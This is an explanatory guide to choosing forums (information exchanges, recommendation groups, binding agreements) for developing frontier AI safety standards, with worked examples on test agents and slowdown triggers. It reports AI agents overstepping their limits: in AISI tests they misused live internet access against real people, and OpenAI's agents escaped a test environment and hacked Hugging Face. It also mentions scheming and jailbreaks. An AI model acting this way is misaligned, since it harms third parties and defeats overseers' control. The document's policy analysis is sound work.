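# Choosing multi-stakeholder forums for developing frontier AI safety standards

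## What a standards forum produces, and the three kinds of process

A frontier AI safety standard is a shared, written expectation about how developers test, secure, release or monitor the most capable AI models. Companies, governments, researchers and civil society groups develop these standards in forums that range from one-day workshops to permanent bodies with their own staff. A forum may produce notes on what people said, joint advice, or a text that the participants promise to follow. Who should attend and how much the forum will cost depend largely on which of these the organisers want.

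A question that troubled several organisations in 2026 illustrates the difference: what should a developer do before letting an AI agent reach the live internet in a test? An agent is an AI system that takes actions on its own to pursue a goal, such as browsing or running code. Testers can have a good reason to allow internet access. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates frontier models, once did so in a test of agents' hacking ability because a real attacker would have access too. In a small number of runs, the agents misused this access and took sustained action against real people, as AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

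Parties could share experience of the problem. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then tightened internet access, began to monitor runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It published an account of these changes in the hope of helping others. If ten developers met and each gave a similar account, they would all learn more without taking on any obligations to one another.

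They could also give advice. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI, because an executive order told federal agencies to use the new term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. For internet access, the agencies recommend a strict list of permitted connections and a monitored gateway for whatever access the agent needs, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A developer that leaves the connection open breaks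 no commitment, because the practices are only advice.

Alternatively, the parties could bind themselves. For example, developers might sign an agreement not to give a test agent live access until someone outside the company has tried the emergency shutdown. OpenAI has adopted a stricter rule for training, but on its own. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it decided to train frontier models without internet access and built an offline copy of web material, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI will lift the restriction when it judges its safeguards good enough, but it has not said what would count, and the rule does not bind its competitors. A joint agreement would set the conditions for lifting the restriction and bind the competitors that signed it, but developers do not seem to have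 made one by December 2026.

### Framework, practice, standard and law

OpenAI's rule, the American practices and a formal international standard differ in who wrote them and in what happens to a developer who doesn't follow them, though they can look alike in a news report.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that people build on them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it by danger, as highly capable AI whose capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety. The two definitions mostly cover the same models. But a forum that uses the second has to decide which capabilities are dangerous before it can say whom its standard covers, and its members may disagree about that.

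"Standard" is an even looser word. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) borrows a definition as broad as "a variety of rules and norms in everyday use". It helps to distinguish four levels.

A company's *safety framework* is its own policy. It typically names a few severe risks, sets capability thresholds, and commits the company to particular assessments and safeguards once a model reaches them. Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The frameworks were stronger on some matters specific to frontier AI, such as third-party testing, but weaker on basics. Many do not define risk or explain why their thresholds are set where they are. A framework is not a safety standard in the sense used here, because a single company writes it and can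 change it.

A *shared practice* is something that several developers do, or that a competent body recommends to all of them, without any formal approval. AISI wants to help establish such practices for frontier development. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that they could later inform formal standards and that AISI is not seeking to mandate anything. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, from November 2026, covers much of the same ground as the American practices from the month before. Both recommend that testers keep an agent's permissions narrow and have working shutdown procedures. When two governments give similar advice within a month, the advice starts to look settled, but this is not evidence that developers follow it.

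A *formal standard* is developed by consensus and approved by a recognised body. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews its standards every five years, and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, reviews its own every three to twelve. Ziosi and colleagues write that formal standards have a mature vocabulary and decades of use in fields such as medical devices and aviation, but are abstract and slow to change. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI, do not explicitly address serious incident reporting. A developer with a question about test agents and the live internet would get little specific help from either.

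A *legal duty* is the level at which the state can punish a departure. Duties and voluntary requests often appear together, and a single incident, such as an agent escaping, could easily fall under both. Under the reporting stage of the American practices, as The Vanguard USA summarises it, an organisation should meet whatever legal requirements apply to it, including any obligation to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. It should also voluntarily share details of control failures and near-misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA.

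### Three kinds of process

Sorting forums by their end product comes from environmental policy. *Better Decisions through Consultation and Collaboration*, a manual by Dalton and Harter from around 2008, was written to help US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) staff choose how to involve outsiders in a policy, plan or regulation. The manual defines these processes by what follows the discussions and lists five possible outcomes: outreach, information exchange, recommendations, agreements and stakeholder action. Information exchange, recommendations and agreements apply most readily to frontier AI.

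A *forum* is any organised process in which several parties work on a common question. The *convener* brings them together and sets the question, the rules and the end product. *Stakeholders* have a direct or indirect interest in the decision, and EPA lists six groups of them. On the question of test agents, developers must carry out the decision, and their customers are the beneficiaries. EPA's "neighbors", the people an action might harm, would include Hugging Face and anyone else whose servers an agent could reach. The remaining three groups are vendors, other public authorities and advocacy groups.

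In an *information exchange*, participants share data, experience and views but make no group decision. The exchange produces a record of what individuals said, and perhaps a better understanding of the problem. NIST held one on 14 May 2026 about incidents involving AI systems, and more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere attended, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

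A *recommendation-setting process* ends with nonbinding joint advice from a chosen group. EPA states that the agency need not adopt the advice, and that members need not support the agency's final decision, even if it reflects what they recommended.

An *agreement-seeking process* aims to produce a text that the parties themselves commit to carrying out. Even when the text has no legal force, a party that fails to deliver risks its credibility. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) are an example. Among other things, the companies agreed to be publicly transparent about how they implement the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. They also agreed to share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments.

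EPA compares the three as follows.

| | Information exchange | Recommendations | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attends | Anyone; attendance varies | Selected or invited members; stable | Selected or invited members; stable |
| Whom they represent | Themselves | Themselves, an organisation or a constituency | Themselves, an organisation or a constituency |
| How the group decides | It does not; individual statements only | Consensus or vote | Consensus or vote |
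| Whether decisions last | No decision to last | Advisory only | Usually |
| Useful size | Tens to hundreds | 10 to 25 | 10 to 25 |
| Meetings | Intermittent | Regular | Regular |
| Relative cost | $ | $$ | $$$ |

These are practitioners' rules of thumb, and a forum of thirty may still succeed. EPA is inconsistent on one point, since its comparison allows an agreement by vote while the accompanying text mentions only consensus (a word that each forum has to define for itself). EPA also argues that an agreement, though the most expensive to reach, can save time overall because the parties put it into effect quickly and rarely go to court. That may well be true of environmental rules, but Harter was a pioneer of consensus methods in government and Dalton had helped with more than twenty regulatory negotiations and policy dialogues, so neither was disinterested.

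Readers can easily misclassify a forum if they judge it by what the convener published afterwards. NIST wrote a report on its May workshop, and the ten practices of October build on the same event. The 400 participants gave their views, but the agencies decided what to write, and the participants adopted neither document. Members of a task group in a NIST consortium did give feedback on the practices, as ExecutiveGov notes, though the agencies still wrote them. The practices plainly give advice, but for most of the outsiders involved the process was an exchange, so citing the practices as the joint advice of industry and civil society overstates those groups' role.

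The distinction also has legal consequences for US agencies. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally applies when an agency sets up or controls a group to get collective advice, and it requires a fair balance of viewpoints. It does not cover meetings where people give only individual input. EPA tells its staff to manage an exchange carefully so that it does not produce group advice, because how the group behaves can expose the meeting to challenge, regardless of what the invitation called it.

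Moving from one kind of process to another is sometimes reasonable. EPA describes a continuum of processes and suggests that a convener with a complicated issue may want to run different ones in successive phases. NIST seems to be doing something like this. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the workshop as the start of a longer effort, with a standing community of interest to exchange lessons, a task group for organisations that build or evaluate highly capable agents, and revised guidance on incident response.

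Formal standards bodies fit the scheme less neatly because their members work towards consensus on a text, as they would in negotiating an agreement. EPA lists the American Society of Testing and Materials, which writes technical standards, as an example under recommendations. This is reasonable because the people who approve a standard agree on its wording but don't thereby promise to apply it. The standard stays close to advice until a law, a contract or a public commitment obliges somebody to comply.

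### The two outcomes left out

Outreach means giving people information and receiving their reactions. EPA's examples are fact sheets, websites, press releases and public comment periods. Participants do not answer one another or build on one another's ideas, so outreach is not a forum in the sense above. OpenAI's blog post about offline training was outreach. By EPA's account, an agency is also doing outreach when it posts a draft and collects written comments. Nearly every forum needs some outreach, and EPA leaves the details to other manuals.

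Stakeholder action is harder to rule out. EPA intends it for problems that regulation cannot solve or that no legal authority covers, and where the agency does not have to make the decision. An industry or a community devises a remedy and carries it out itself, with EPA as sponsor or participant. Voluntary programmes to reduce pollution are the typical example. EPA puts the useful group size at 10 to 25 again and the cost at the middle level, and it expects the decisions to last only "in some cases".

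Much frontier AI safety work fits that description, because the companies hold the models and would have to carry out almost any standard a forum produced. But "stakeholder action" describes who does the work afterwards, while "recommendation" and "agreement" describe what the group has produced, so a voluntary industry programme can belong under several headings at once. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that frontier developers support, has mandates to identify best practices, advance research and facilitate information sharing. Its *FMF Information Sharing* records that member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This programme is both an agreement, because the firms signed one, and an exchange, because they share information under it.

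The solution is to classify each product rather than the organisation. The Frontier Model Forum warns that conflating mechanisms with different purposes and obligations risks producing systems that are badly scoped and hard to enforce. The word "information" is especially likely to cause confusion. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among many parties from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated government body. Only the first is an information exchange in EPA's sense.

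### Other schemes, and how far this one travels

Suzanne Orenstein, Lucy Moore and Susan Sherry place much the same processes on a spectrum with five headings: explore or inform, consult, advise, decide, and implement. Advising corresponds to EPA's recommendations, deciding corresponds to its agreements, and implementing includes much of stakeholder action. The match is close, but it should not count as independent support because Dalton and Harter list Orenstein among the contributors to their manual.

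A Policy Consensus Initiative guide for public leaders uses a four-point scale, ordered by how much of a decision leaders share with the public: inform, consult, engage and collaborate. Consensus recommendations and shared decisions both fall under "collaborate", whereas EPA separates them. EPA's division is more useful for frontier AI because a company will care a great deal whether it has given advice or made a promise. The four-point scale also depends on a public official having a decision to share, and at present companies make many of the decisions about how to test the frontier models they build.

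The same fact limits EPA's scheme, which covers environmental rules, permits and clean-ups. It applies to frontier AI only by analogy, and published work that applies it to AI forums is hard to find. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* is fairly close in subject, but it is about what government institutes can contribute to international standard-setting.

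Most of the comparison should also apply to frontier AI standards. Four hundred people cannot draft a text together, whatever its subject. The entry on whether agreements last is probably the weakest. EPA reports that regulated companies often begin to follow a negotiated rule before it is official, presumably because they know the rule is coming. A developer that signs a voluntary text on test agents may have no such expectation, in which case the entry's "usually" is too optimistic.

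## Diagnosing a safety question and matching it to a process

A convener can easily choose a process by accident. Hundreds of people invited to an open workshop are too large a group to draft a text, and it is awkward to tell fifteen companies called together to negotiate that the question needed only an exchange of experience. Dalton and Harter therefore put two assessments before the first meeting. In the internal assessment, staff work out what their own agency wants. In the external one, they or somebody neutral ask the parties what they want. The six steps below draw on both assessments, with some changes for frontier AI.

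### The procedure, step by step

The convener begins by stating the question in one paragraph. EPA's *Stage 3*, the manual's chapter on designing a process, sets this limit and gives a mock example for each kind of process. In the information exchange, the agency presents options for controlling an imaginary pollutant, dimethyl chickenwire, and individuals suggest others. The advisory committee recommends acceptable ways to handle waste from making circuit boards. The negotiating committee tries to agree on how much sediment and dimethyl chickenwire a river can take each day.

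For test agents, the paragraph might read, "The purpose of this group is to recommend what a developer should check before giving an agent live internet access in a test." A convener who can't decide whether the verb should be "discuss", "recommend" or "agree" has not finished this step. EPA expects staff to settle the wording after hearing from the parties, but an early draft gives the parties something specific to object to.

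Next, the convener names the end product. The products on EPA's checklist range from comments, data and a meeting summary to the full text of an agreement or rule. The checklist separates a list of options with analysis from a list of options with recommendations. A group can compile the analysis from individual contributions, but it has to reach a joint judgement before it can recommend anything. A 1997 report by the Society of Professionals in Dispute Resolution, which Dalton and Harter reprint, warns that people become less willing to take part next time if a convener calls a meeting to share information and then expects an agreement, or advertises consensus-building when it only wants to gather views.

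The third step is to find out who can act on the product. Oregon's Public Policy Dispute Resolution Program, in its handbook *Collaborative Approaches* (2000), suggests looking for, among others, anyone who would implement a decision, could block it or could challenge it in court. At an AI developer, a safety researcher may understand test agents better than anyone but have no power to delay a release. That researcher is enough for an exchange, but an agreement needs someone who can commit the company, or who can reach that person between meetings. EPA wants its representatives to be senior enough to speak with some authority, but not so senior that they have no time to prepare.

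The convener should also examine its own organisation. Managers who do not understand how much of the decision their staff are sharing with the group may later reopen issues that the group thought it had settled. There is also little point in the group producing something that nobody with power over the matter wants.

The convener interviews the parties only after this, and before inviting them. In a contentious case, someone neutral should conduct the interviews. Dalton and Harter call this person a convener, but Oregon's term, "assessor", avoids confusion with the body that sponsors the forum. The assessor promises confidentiality and asks each party which issues matter, which should be left out, what data it holds and what outcome it thinks is realistic.

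The most revealing question is what the party will do if no forum takes place. Negotiators call this its BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Oregon's Public Policy Dispute Resolution Program says that a party with a better alternative should usually stay out. Dalton and Harter describe a case where EPA strongly wanted to negotiate a rule but the main industry group preferred to seek relief through legislation. If the talks had gone ahead, the group would not have been fully committed. An AI developer that expects a more lenient rule from its government than from a forum is in a similar position.

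The assessor then reports what people said, without naming them, and recommends a process, a schedule and a list of participants. A page or two may be enough for an exchange. The sponsor can correct facts but should not rewrite the findings. Dalton and Harter advise agencies to start talking to stakeholders six to 18 months before a process begins. That is too long for many frontier AI questions, but an assessor can still make ten half-hour calls in a week.

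The fifth step is to choose a process. Dalton and Harter offer four short charts for this, based on the convener's goal, its preferred role, the stage of the decision and the state of the parties. A convener that wants opinions, or does not yet know who all the parties are, should consider an exchange. If it wants fully developed ideas from outside but means to decide alone, recommendations fit better. An agreement suits a convener that needs other people's support to carry out the decision, provided those people are organised and want to collaborate.

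The charts don't weight their criteria, so they can give conflicting answers. For example, NIST might want a durable agreement on test agents, which favors a negotiation, but not yet know every firm that builds them, which favors an exchange. In such a case, the state of the parties should take priority over the desired outcome, because an agreement needs parties who are able to sign it.

A process that seeks agreement must also meet the longer list of conditions in the 1997 report. The issue must be negotiable and a high priority, and its outcome must be in doubt. The convener must be able to identify the interests and find representatives for them. There must be enough time and money, a favourable political climate and a sponsor willing to use the process. Oregon's list is nearly the same, but this is weak corroboration because the programme adapted its list from the 1997 report, and Dalton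 sat on the committee that wrote that report. If a condition is not met and the convener cannot fix that, advice or an exchange is usually still possible.

Finally, the convener sets a date to review the choice and puts it in the invitation. Dalton and Harter suggest asking whether the group is still making progress and learning new things, and whether the end product is still appropriate. Because a fixed date may come too late in frontier AI, the invitation can also name events that trigger an earlier review, such as a serious incident or a model doing something the group had assumed no model could do.

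### Joint action and conflict of interest

Whether a forum should produce advice or an agreement depends mostly on whether the parties must act jointly. A developer that closes a hole in its own test environment is probably better off even if its competitors do nothing, so good advice should be enough. But a developer that delays a profitable model while its competitors go ahead loses revenue for a benefit it may not get. It will want to know that its competitors are bound too, so the parties need an agreement. They also need one when several parties can each block the result. Alternatively, a government with the necessary powers can impose the same duty on everyone by law, in which case the forum need only advise that government.

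A party has a conflict of interest if it gains from a particular answer. Nearly every developer has one, because it sells the models that a standard would constrain. This does limited harm in an exchange, where listeners know who is speaking and can discount what they say. The risk is greater in a recommendation, because a group's advice looks more impartial than its members' separate opinions. A strong conflict is therefore a reason to have people without a stake write the recommendation, with developers only giving evidence. That evidence also needs checking. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that conflicts of interest, legal concerns and competition could bias the data that companies choose to share.

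In a negotiation, by contrast, differing interests can help, because a party can give up something it values little for something it values more. Oregon's Public Policy Dispute Resolution Program considers varied interests favorable to negotiation for this reason. It is less hopeful when one side's gain is the other's loss.

### Maturity of the evidence

When evidence is thin, there is reason to exchange data or ask for advice before anyone commits to anything. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something highly dangerous. According to the paper, the main objection is that researchers understand capabilities poorly and new ones emerge fast, so the list would be inaccurate and incomplete, and experts might not agree on it in time for it to be useful. Pistillo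 replies that experts can start with the parts they agree on.

The reply works well for advice, which can record disagreements and is voluntary. It works less well for a binding text, because if every signatory had to test for the agreed skills, companies might neglect the disputed ones, which could turn out to matter more. Parties that want to commit to something while the evidence is immature can commit to producing the evidence, for instance by running the same tests and pooling the results.

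More evidence will not settle every dispute. Oregon's handbook distinguishes conflicts over data from conflicts over values, which it says leave little room for negotiation. Two experts may agree on how much a model raises the chance of an attack and still disagree about whether that increase is acceptable. Another technical workshop would not resolve that disagreement.

### Trust

The remedy for low trust depends on whom the parties distrust. If they distrust the convener, someone else should run the process. A government agency knows the issues and has the authority to invite people, but Dalton and Harter note that parties may think it biased or may not trust it with confidential information. A facilitator from outside the agency can help with both problems. Ideally the participants help choose this person. If they cannot, they should at least be able to ask for a replacement.

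Low trust among the parties is a reason to hold a small exchange with confidentiality rules, or to use an intermediary who removes the names from reports before passing them on. The usual advice is to start with an exchange because it requires the least of them, and EPA says that exchanges can build trust and improve relationships. But EPA also observes that a party may find it hard to admit a weakness unless it can take part in managing it. A developer that describes an agent's escape at an open workshop reveals it to competitors and to any journalist in the room.

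Low trust does not rule out an agreement. EPA reports that agencies have repeatedly used agreement-seeking processes during controversies. A binding text can specify how the parties will check on one another, so that they need less trust. However, drafting these provisions takes time, and the parties have to accept inspection.

### Urgency, and how long a standard takes

Developing an ISO standard usually takes about three years, according to Pistillo. Models change a good deal in that time. When OpenAI published its safety framework in December 2023, the latest publicly available model was GPT-4. By January 2025, 13 months later, OpenAI's newer models had meaningfully surpassed GPT-4, Pistillo writes, and had raised dangers that the framework did not cover, such as scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. An ISO project that began when the framework was published would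 finish around December 2026. Its drafters would have started with GPT-4 in mind and published the standard in the year it became widely known that OpenAI's agents could hack Hugging Face.

The gap depends on the rate of change. If a measured capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(36/*d*) in three years, which is 8 if it doubles every year, 64 if every six months, and 512 if every four months. These rates are illustrations, and a model that scores twice as high on a test is not necessarily twice as dangerous. Still, at any of these rates, a standard that names particular capabilities will quickly become outdated. A standard on how to document a test or report an incident should last longer. It may make sense to put the durable parts in a formal standard and leave thresholds and test lists to a smaller group that can revise them every few months.

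Other processes are much faster. NIST and its partner agencies published their ten practices about five months after the workshop on AI incidents. The UK government commissioned the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI in November 2023, and an interim version was ready by May 2024, according to Pouget and colleagues. Both were presumably fast largely because contributors didn't have to approve a common text.

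A convener in a hurry should ask whether the parties need any common rule soon or need the right one. For example, if AI agents get out of a test and reach another company's servers, the testers must know whom to call. It matters little whether the phone number belongs to a government centre or an industry body, as long as everyone has the same one. A small group can pick a number within weeks and change it later. A method for testing biological capability has to be right, because if it misses a dangerous skill, every developer that uses it will be falsely reassured. Urgency then justifies provisional advice with an expiry date, but it is a poor reason to make the advice binding.

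Dalton and Harter suggest an exchange when the decision is far off. When it is close and the agency expects people to challenge it, they suggest recommendations or an agreement, even though these take longer to arrange. They expect the agency to make up the time by avoiding legal challenges, though researchers dispute whether negotiated rules save time. With a voluntary standard, avoiding challenges may save less time, because a developer that dislikes the standard can ignore it.

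### The arithmetic of group size

More parties make an exchange richer, since each brings experience and nobody has to accept what the others say, but they make a joint text harder to agree on. A group of *n* parties contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair may have a disagreement to resolve. If each party independently accepts a given text with probability 0.95, the probability that all of them accept it is 0.95 to the power *n*.

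| Parties | Pairs | Probability that all accept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 105 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 300 | 0.28 |

So a text that almost everybody likes will probably fail in a group of 25 if any member can veto it. For an even chance of success, each party would have to accept with a probability of about 0.973. If the group can instead go ahead with up to two dissenters, the text's probability of success rises from 0.28 to 0.87. This helps only if the text can work without the dissenters. A standard on documenting tests probably can, but an agreement to slow development may be worthless if one of the two is a leading developer.

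The number of separate decisions also matters. If 15 parties vote on ten items and each accepts each item with probability 0.99, the chance that no one objects to anything is 0.22. EPA describes a committee that required unanimity on everything and spent hours trying to set a meeting date. It recovered by deciding on packages of recommendations and treating a package as agreed if no one opposed it.

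The model leaves out several things, chiefly that bargaining changes the text. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks 195 member states to approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. With that many parties, the model's probability of approval is about 1 in 22,000. The summaries still get approved, because delegates rewrite sentences until nobody objects.

Reaching agreement takes them a long time and may make the content less accurate. The whole assessment typically takes five to seven years, and Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. The falling probabilities are therefore better read as a sign of how much bargaining a large group will need than as a forecast of failure.

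Acceptances are not independent either. Companies may sign because their competitors have signed, or refuse together because they share a trade association. If 25 organisations form five caucuses and each caucus takes a single position, the table's figure for five parties applies. But the members of each caucus still have to agree among themselves, so some of the difficulty moves into the caucuses.

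### Hard combinations

Skipping the interviews is probably worst when a question is urgent and trust is low, which is also when it is most tempting. EPA describes a public meeting about a highly controversial site polluted with PCBs, which are toxic industrial chemicals. Staff hired the facilitator two days beforehand, which left little time to work out an agenda with the stakeholders, and the meeting increased the public's distrust of the agency.

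The immediate need is better handled separately from the lasting one. A body with its own authority, such as a government AI institute, can publish interim advice at once without anyone's consent, as long as it labels the advice provisional. Meanwhile, an assessor can hold short, confidential interviews for the slower process. The parties don't have to trust one another to read the interim advice, and those who dislike it know when it will expire.

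When a safety question involves many parties and needs a binding text, the people who want a say usually far outnumber those who have to carry it out. The convener can restrict the negotiation to the organisations whose action the text requires, plus a few representatives of other interests, and ask everyone else to comment on drafts. Choosing those representatives is difficult, and an unfair choice can ruin the result.

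A variant is to run two processes side by side, as Pouget and colleagues recommended in 2024 for scientific assessments of AI. They wanted the United Nations to produce a broad report over several years with heavy involvement from governments, and a separate body, led mainly by independent scientists, to assess advanced AI every year. They argued that no single organisation could be inclusive, fast and technically deep at once, and cautioned that tying the two reports together too closely could slow the scientists down. Their proposal concerned scientific reports, which are not binding, but the tension between speed and inclusion should be at least as strong for a standard.

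When the parties must act jointly but the evidence is still poor, they can agree on a procedure without yet setting a numerical limit. For example, developers could promise to run a common set of tests, to tell one another if a model passes a certain point, and to meet within a week when that happens. This commits them to much less than a pause would, but it gives them a working communication channel and some shared data before they negotiate over a pause.

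### Three worked questions

The table below applies the procedure to three questions. The entries are judgements that interviews could overturn, especially those on trust.

| | A new way for agents to leave their test environment | A common method for testing biological capability | A shared trigger for slowing development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What did the agents do, and how can other testers stop it? | Which tests show whether a model gives meaningful help towards a biological weapon? | What observed capability should make every signatory slow down, and by how much? |
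| End product | A confidential technical notice with known fixes | A recommended method with dissents and an expiry date | A signed text with a trigger, a response and a means of checking |
| Who can act | Each test team, for itself | Developers and outside evaluators | Heads of the leading developers, perhaps with governments |
| Must they act jointly? | No, though each gains from the others' reports | Not at first; results are comparable only if they use one method | Yes; each fears that the others will carry on |
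| Urgency | Days; even a partial fix helps | Months; a wrong method gives false reassurance | Unknown; the text must exist before a model reaches the trigger |
| Evidence | Narrow but concrete, mainly logs | Partial, with disputes over what counts as help | Weak on where to put the trigger |
| Trust | Enough to disclose an embarrassing failure | Enough to handle dangerous details | Low among competitors, so checks are essential |
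| Parties | Everyone who runs such tests | 10 to 25 experts, with wider comment where safe | The few developers whose absence would defeat the purpose |
| Conflict of interest | Developers may prefer to stay silent | Developers gain from a lenient test | Leaders and followers gain from different triggers |
| Choice | Information exchange | Recommendation | Agreement, after interviews and a small exchange |
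| Review | After two weeks | After six months, or when a new model defeats the method | After the interviews, before any drafting |

The convener probably does not need a new forum for the escape route. A notice could go out under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement within a day or so. Many others who test agents, including universities and small evaluation companies, are not members, so somebody, perhaps a government institute, would have to pass on a version to them. That version should concentrate on the fix, because the full details might help someone reproduce the escape.

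The biological method needs a joint judgement, so an exchange would do only part of the work. Pistillo gives the example of OpenAI's 2023 framework, which used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in its threshold for chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological risks. Observers could reasonably differ about what that phrase means. Defining it more exactly would be a manageable first task for a group, and Pistillo mentions this as a possible alternative to a full list of precursory capabilities. Independent biologists and evaluators should write the definition, because developers gain from a lenient one.

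Agreeing on a common method now would be premature, even though that is the eventual aim. Nobody yet knows which test is good, and binding every developer to one would make it harder to replace if it proved poor. A developer can also use a good test without waiting for its competitors.

Of the three, only the slowdown trigger requires more than advice. Individual companies have already promised in their safety frameworks to stop scaling or deploying a model if their safeguards prove inadequate. Pistillo cites other researchers' argument that companies are unlikely to pause merely because they cannot show with high confidence that a system is safe. A shared trigger is meant to reduce the disadvantage of pausing by having competitors pause too, but each company would still have an incentive to break its promise.

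The assessor should therefore ask every leading developer what it would do if a competitor reached the trigger first, and what evidence would convince it that the competitor had slowed down. If one developer refuses to take part, the others have to decide whether a text without it is worth having, and they may well conclude that it isn't. The convener could then ask an independent group to recommend how a trigger and its checks might work, so that a design exists if the refusing company changes its mind. Either way, lawyers should review the plan before the first meeting, since competitors who agree to hold back a product may breach competition law.

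### Moving on, and moving back

A question can move from one process to another. In the earlier example, one developer reports the escape route and others search their own logs. At first each report adds something new, but eventually the reports repeat one another, and several teams have independently arrived at the same fix. The question is then ready for a recommendation, and a chosen group can write down the fix, the conditions under which it works, and the tests that show whether it has worked.

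That advice may be enough. If developers follow it, an agreement would add work but little benefit. An agreement is worth pursuing if developers accept the advice but say they will follow it only if their competitors do. It is also worth pursuing if one careless tester can harm everyone else, for example because governments would respond to the next escape by restricting all tests. By this stage the parties know one another and most of the text exists, so they can spend the negotiation on deadlines, checks and what happens when someone fails to comply.

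Dalton and Harter also list reasons to go back to an earlier stage. The group may find it cannot reach agreement, or an outside event may leave too little time. Some parties may walk out because the process cannot meet their needs. In frontier AI, the most likely reason is that a new model overturns the evidence. If a new model defeats the recommended biological test, the experts should return to comparing results rather than defend the old text.

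Going back need not waste the work. EPA quotes an official on a rule about pesticide management plans that was still unfinished after 15 years. He said 26 states had nevertheless used its content to revise their plans. This is one official's recollection, and the states may have expected the rule to become law eventually. Still, it suggests that a convener should publish useful drafts before the final text.

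Whichever way the process moves, the convener has to tell the participants and explain why. People who spoke freely in an exchange may object if others treat their remarks as opening positions in a negotiation. A US agency should also consult its lawyers, because a change of purpose can bring the group under the Federal Advisory Committee Act or require a new charter.

The question may also pass from one organisation to another. Pistillo suggests that developers first build a consensus through the Frontier Model Forum, which can move quickly, and that national or international standards bodies then refine it with a wider range of stakeholders. Computing offers a precedent: the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, a consortium, developed the SERT standard, which later became part of an ISO/IEC standard. This route saves time, but it lets developers write the first definitions, which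 later drafters may find hard to change. A standards body that receives such a text should reconsider the definitions before refining the wording.

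## Running an information exchange

An information exchange needs more rules than a convener might expect for a forum that makes no group decisions. A developer that explains how its agents escaped from a test gives useful information to competitors, regulators and anyone thinking of suing it. It will probably keep quiet unless it knows who will hear the account and what they may do with it.

The main example among frontier developers is the Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to settle the scope and legal protections. It also tried out briefings on its members' published work, including Anthropic's findings on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's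 director told a congressional subcommittee that all six members had joined: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

### Setting the rules

The convener should first decide what members may share. The Forum allows three categories of information. *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data. *Threats* are attempts to steal or manipulate models, and members might share details of who is attacking and how. *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously. The Forum keeps the list short so that the exchange brings together the technical teams who work on those problems.

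A short list can have gaps, and a convener can look for them by asking two people separately whether the draft covers each of several recent incidents. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got out through a flaw in a server that supplied them with software packages. The Forum's first category does not clearly cover that flaw, because it was not in a frontier model, but what the agents did afterwards probably counts as a capability of concern. Two careful readers could disagree about whether to share the flaw, the behaviour or both.

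The rules should also list what participants may not share, including methods for making models more capable. Prices and launch plans should be on the list because sharing them could breach competition law.

Naming people as recipients is better than naming companies, because a warning sent to a general address may never reach the engineer who could act on it. The Forum at first limited sharing to its members. In February 2026 it announced plans for a trial with other frontier companies, and in May it was still describing the work as a pilot among members. A small group is easier to trust, but it leaves out many of the organisations an escaped agent might reach, including Hugging Face.

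Confidentiality rules have to cover both the content of a report and its source. Under the Chatham House Rule, people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. This works for a discussion of ideas but is dangerous for an unfixed flaw, because anyone who repeats the content helps attackers even without naming the source. Each written item therefore needs a label showing who may see it: named recipients, their organisations, all members, or the public. The sender should choose the label, and only the sender should be able to loosen it. An expiry date stops a report from staying secret long after everyone has fixed the problem.

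An intermediary can remove the sender's name to protect the source. With six members this offers limited protection, since each recipient can rule itself out, leaving five candidates, and a detail about the test set-up may reveal which one sent the report. Delaying a report, combining it with others or cutting details can help hide the source, but makes the report less useful. For an urgent report, it is probably better to accept that members will guess the source and to rely on their promise not to exploit that knowledge. Individual employees need separate protection. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests a channel that removes identifying details, so that engineers and whistleblowers can describe failures without fear of repercussions.

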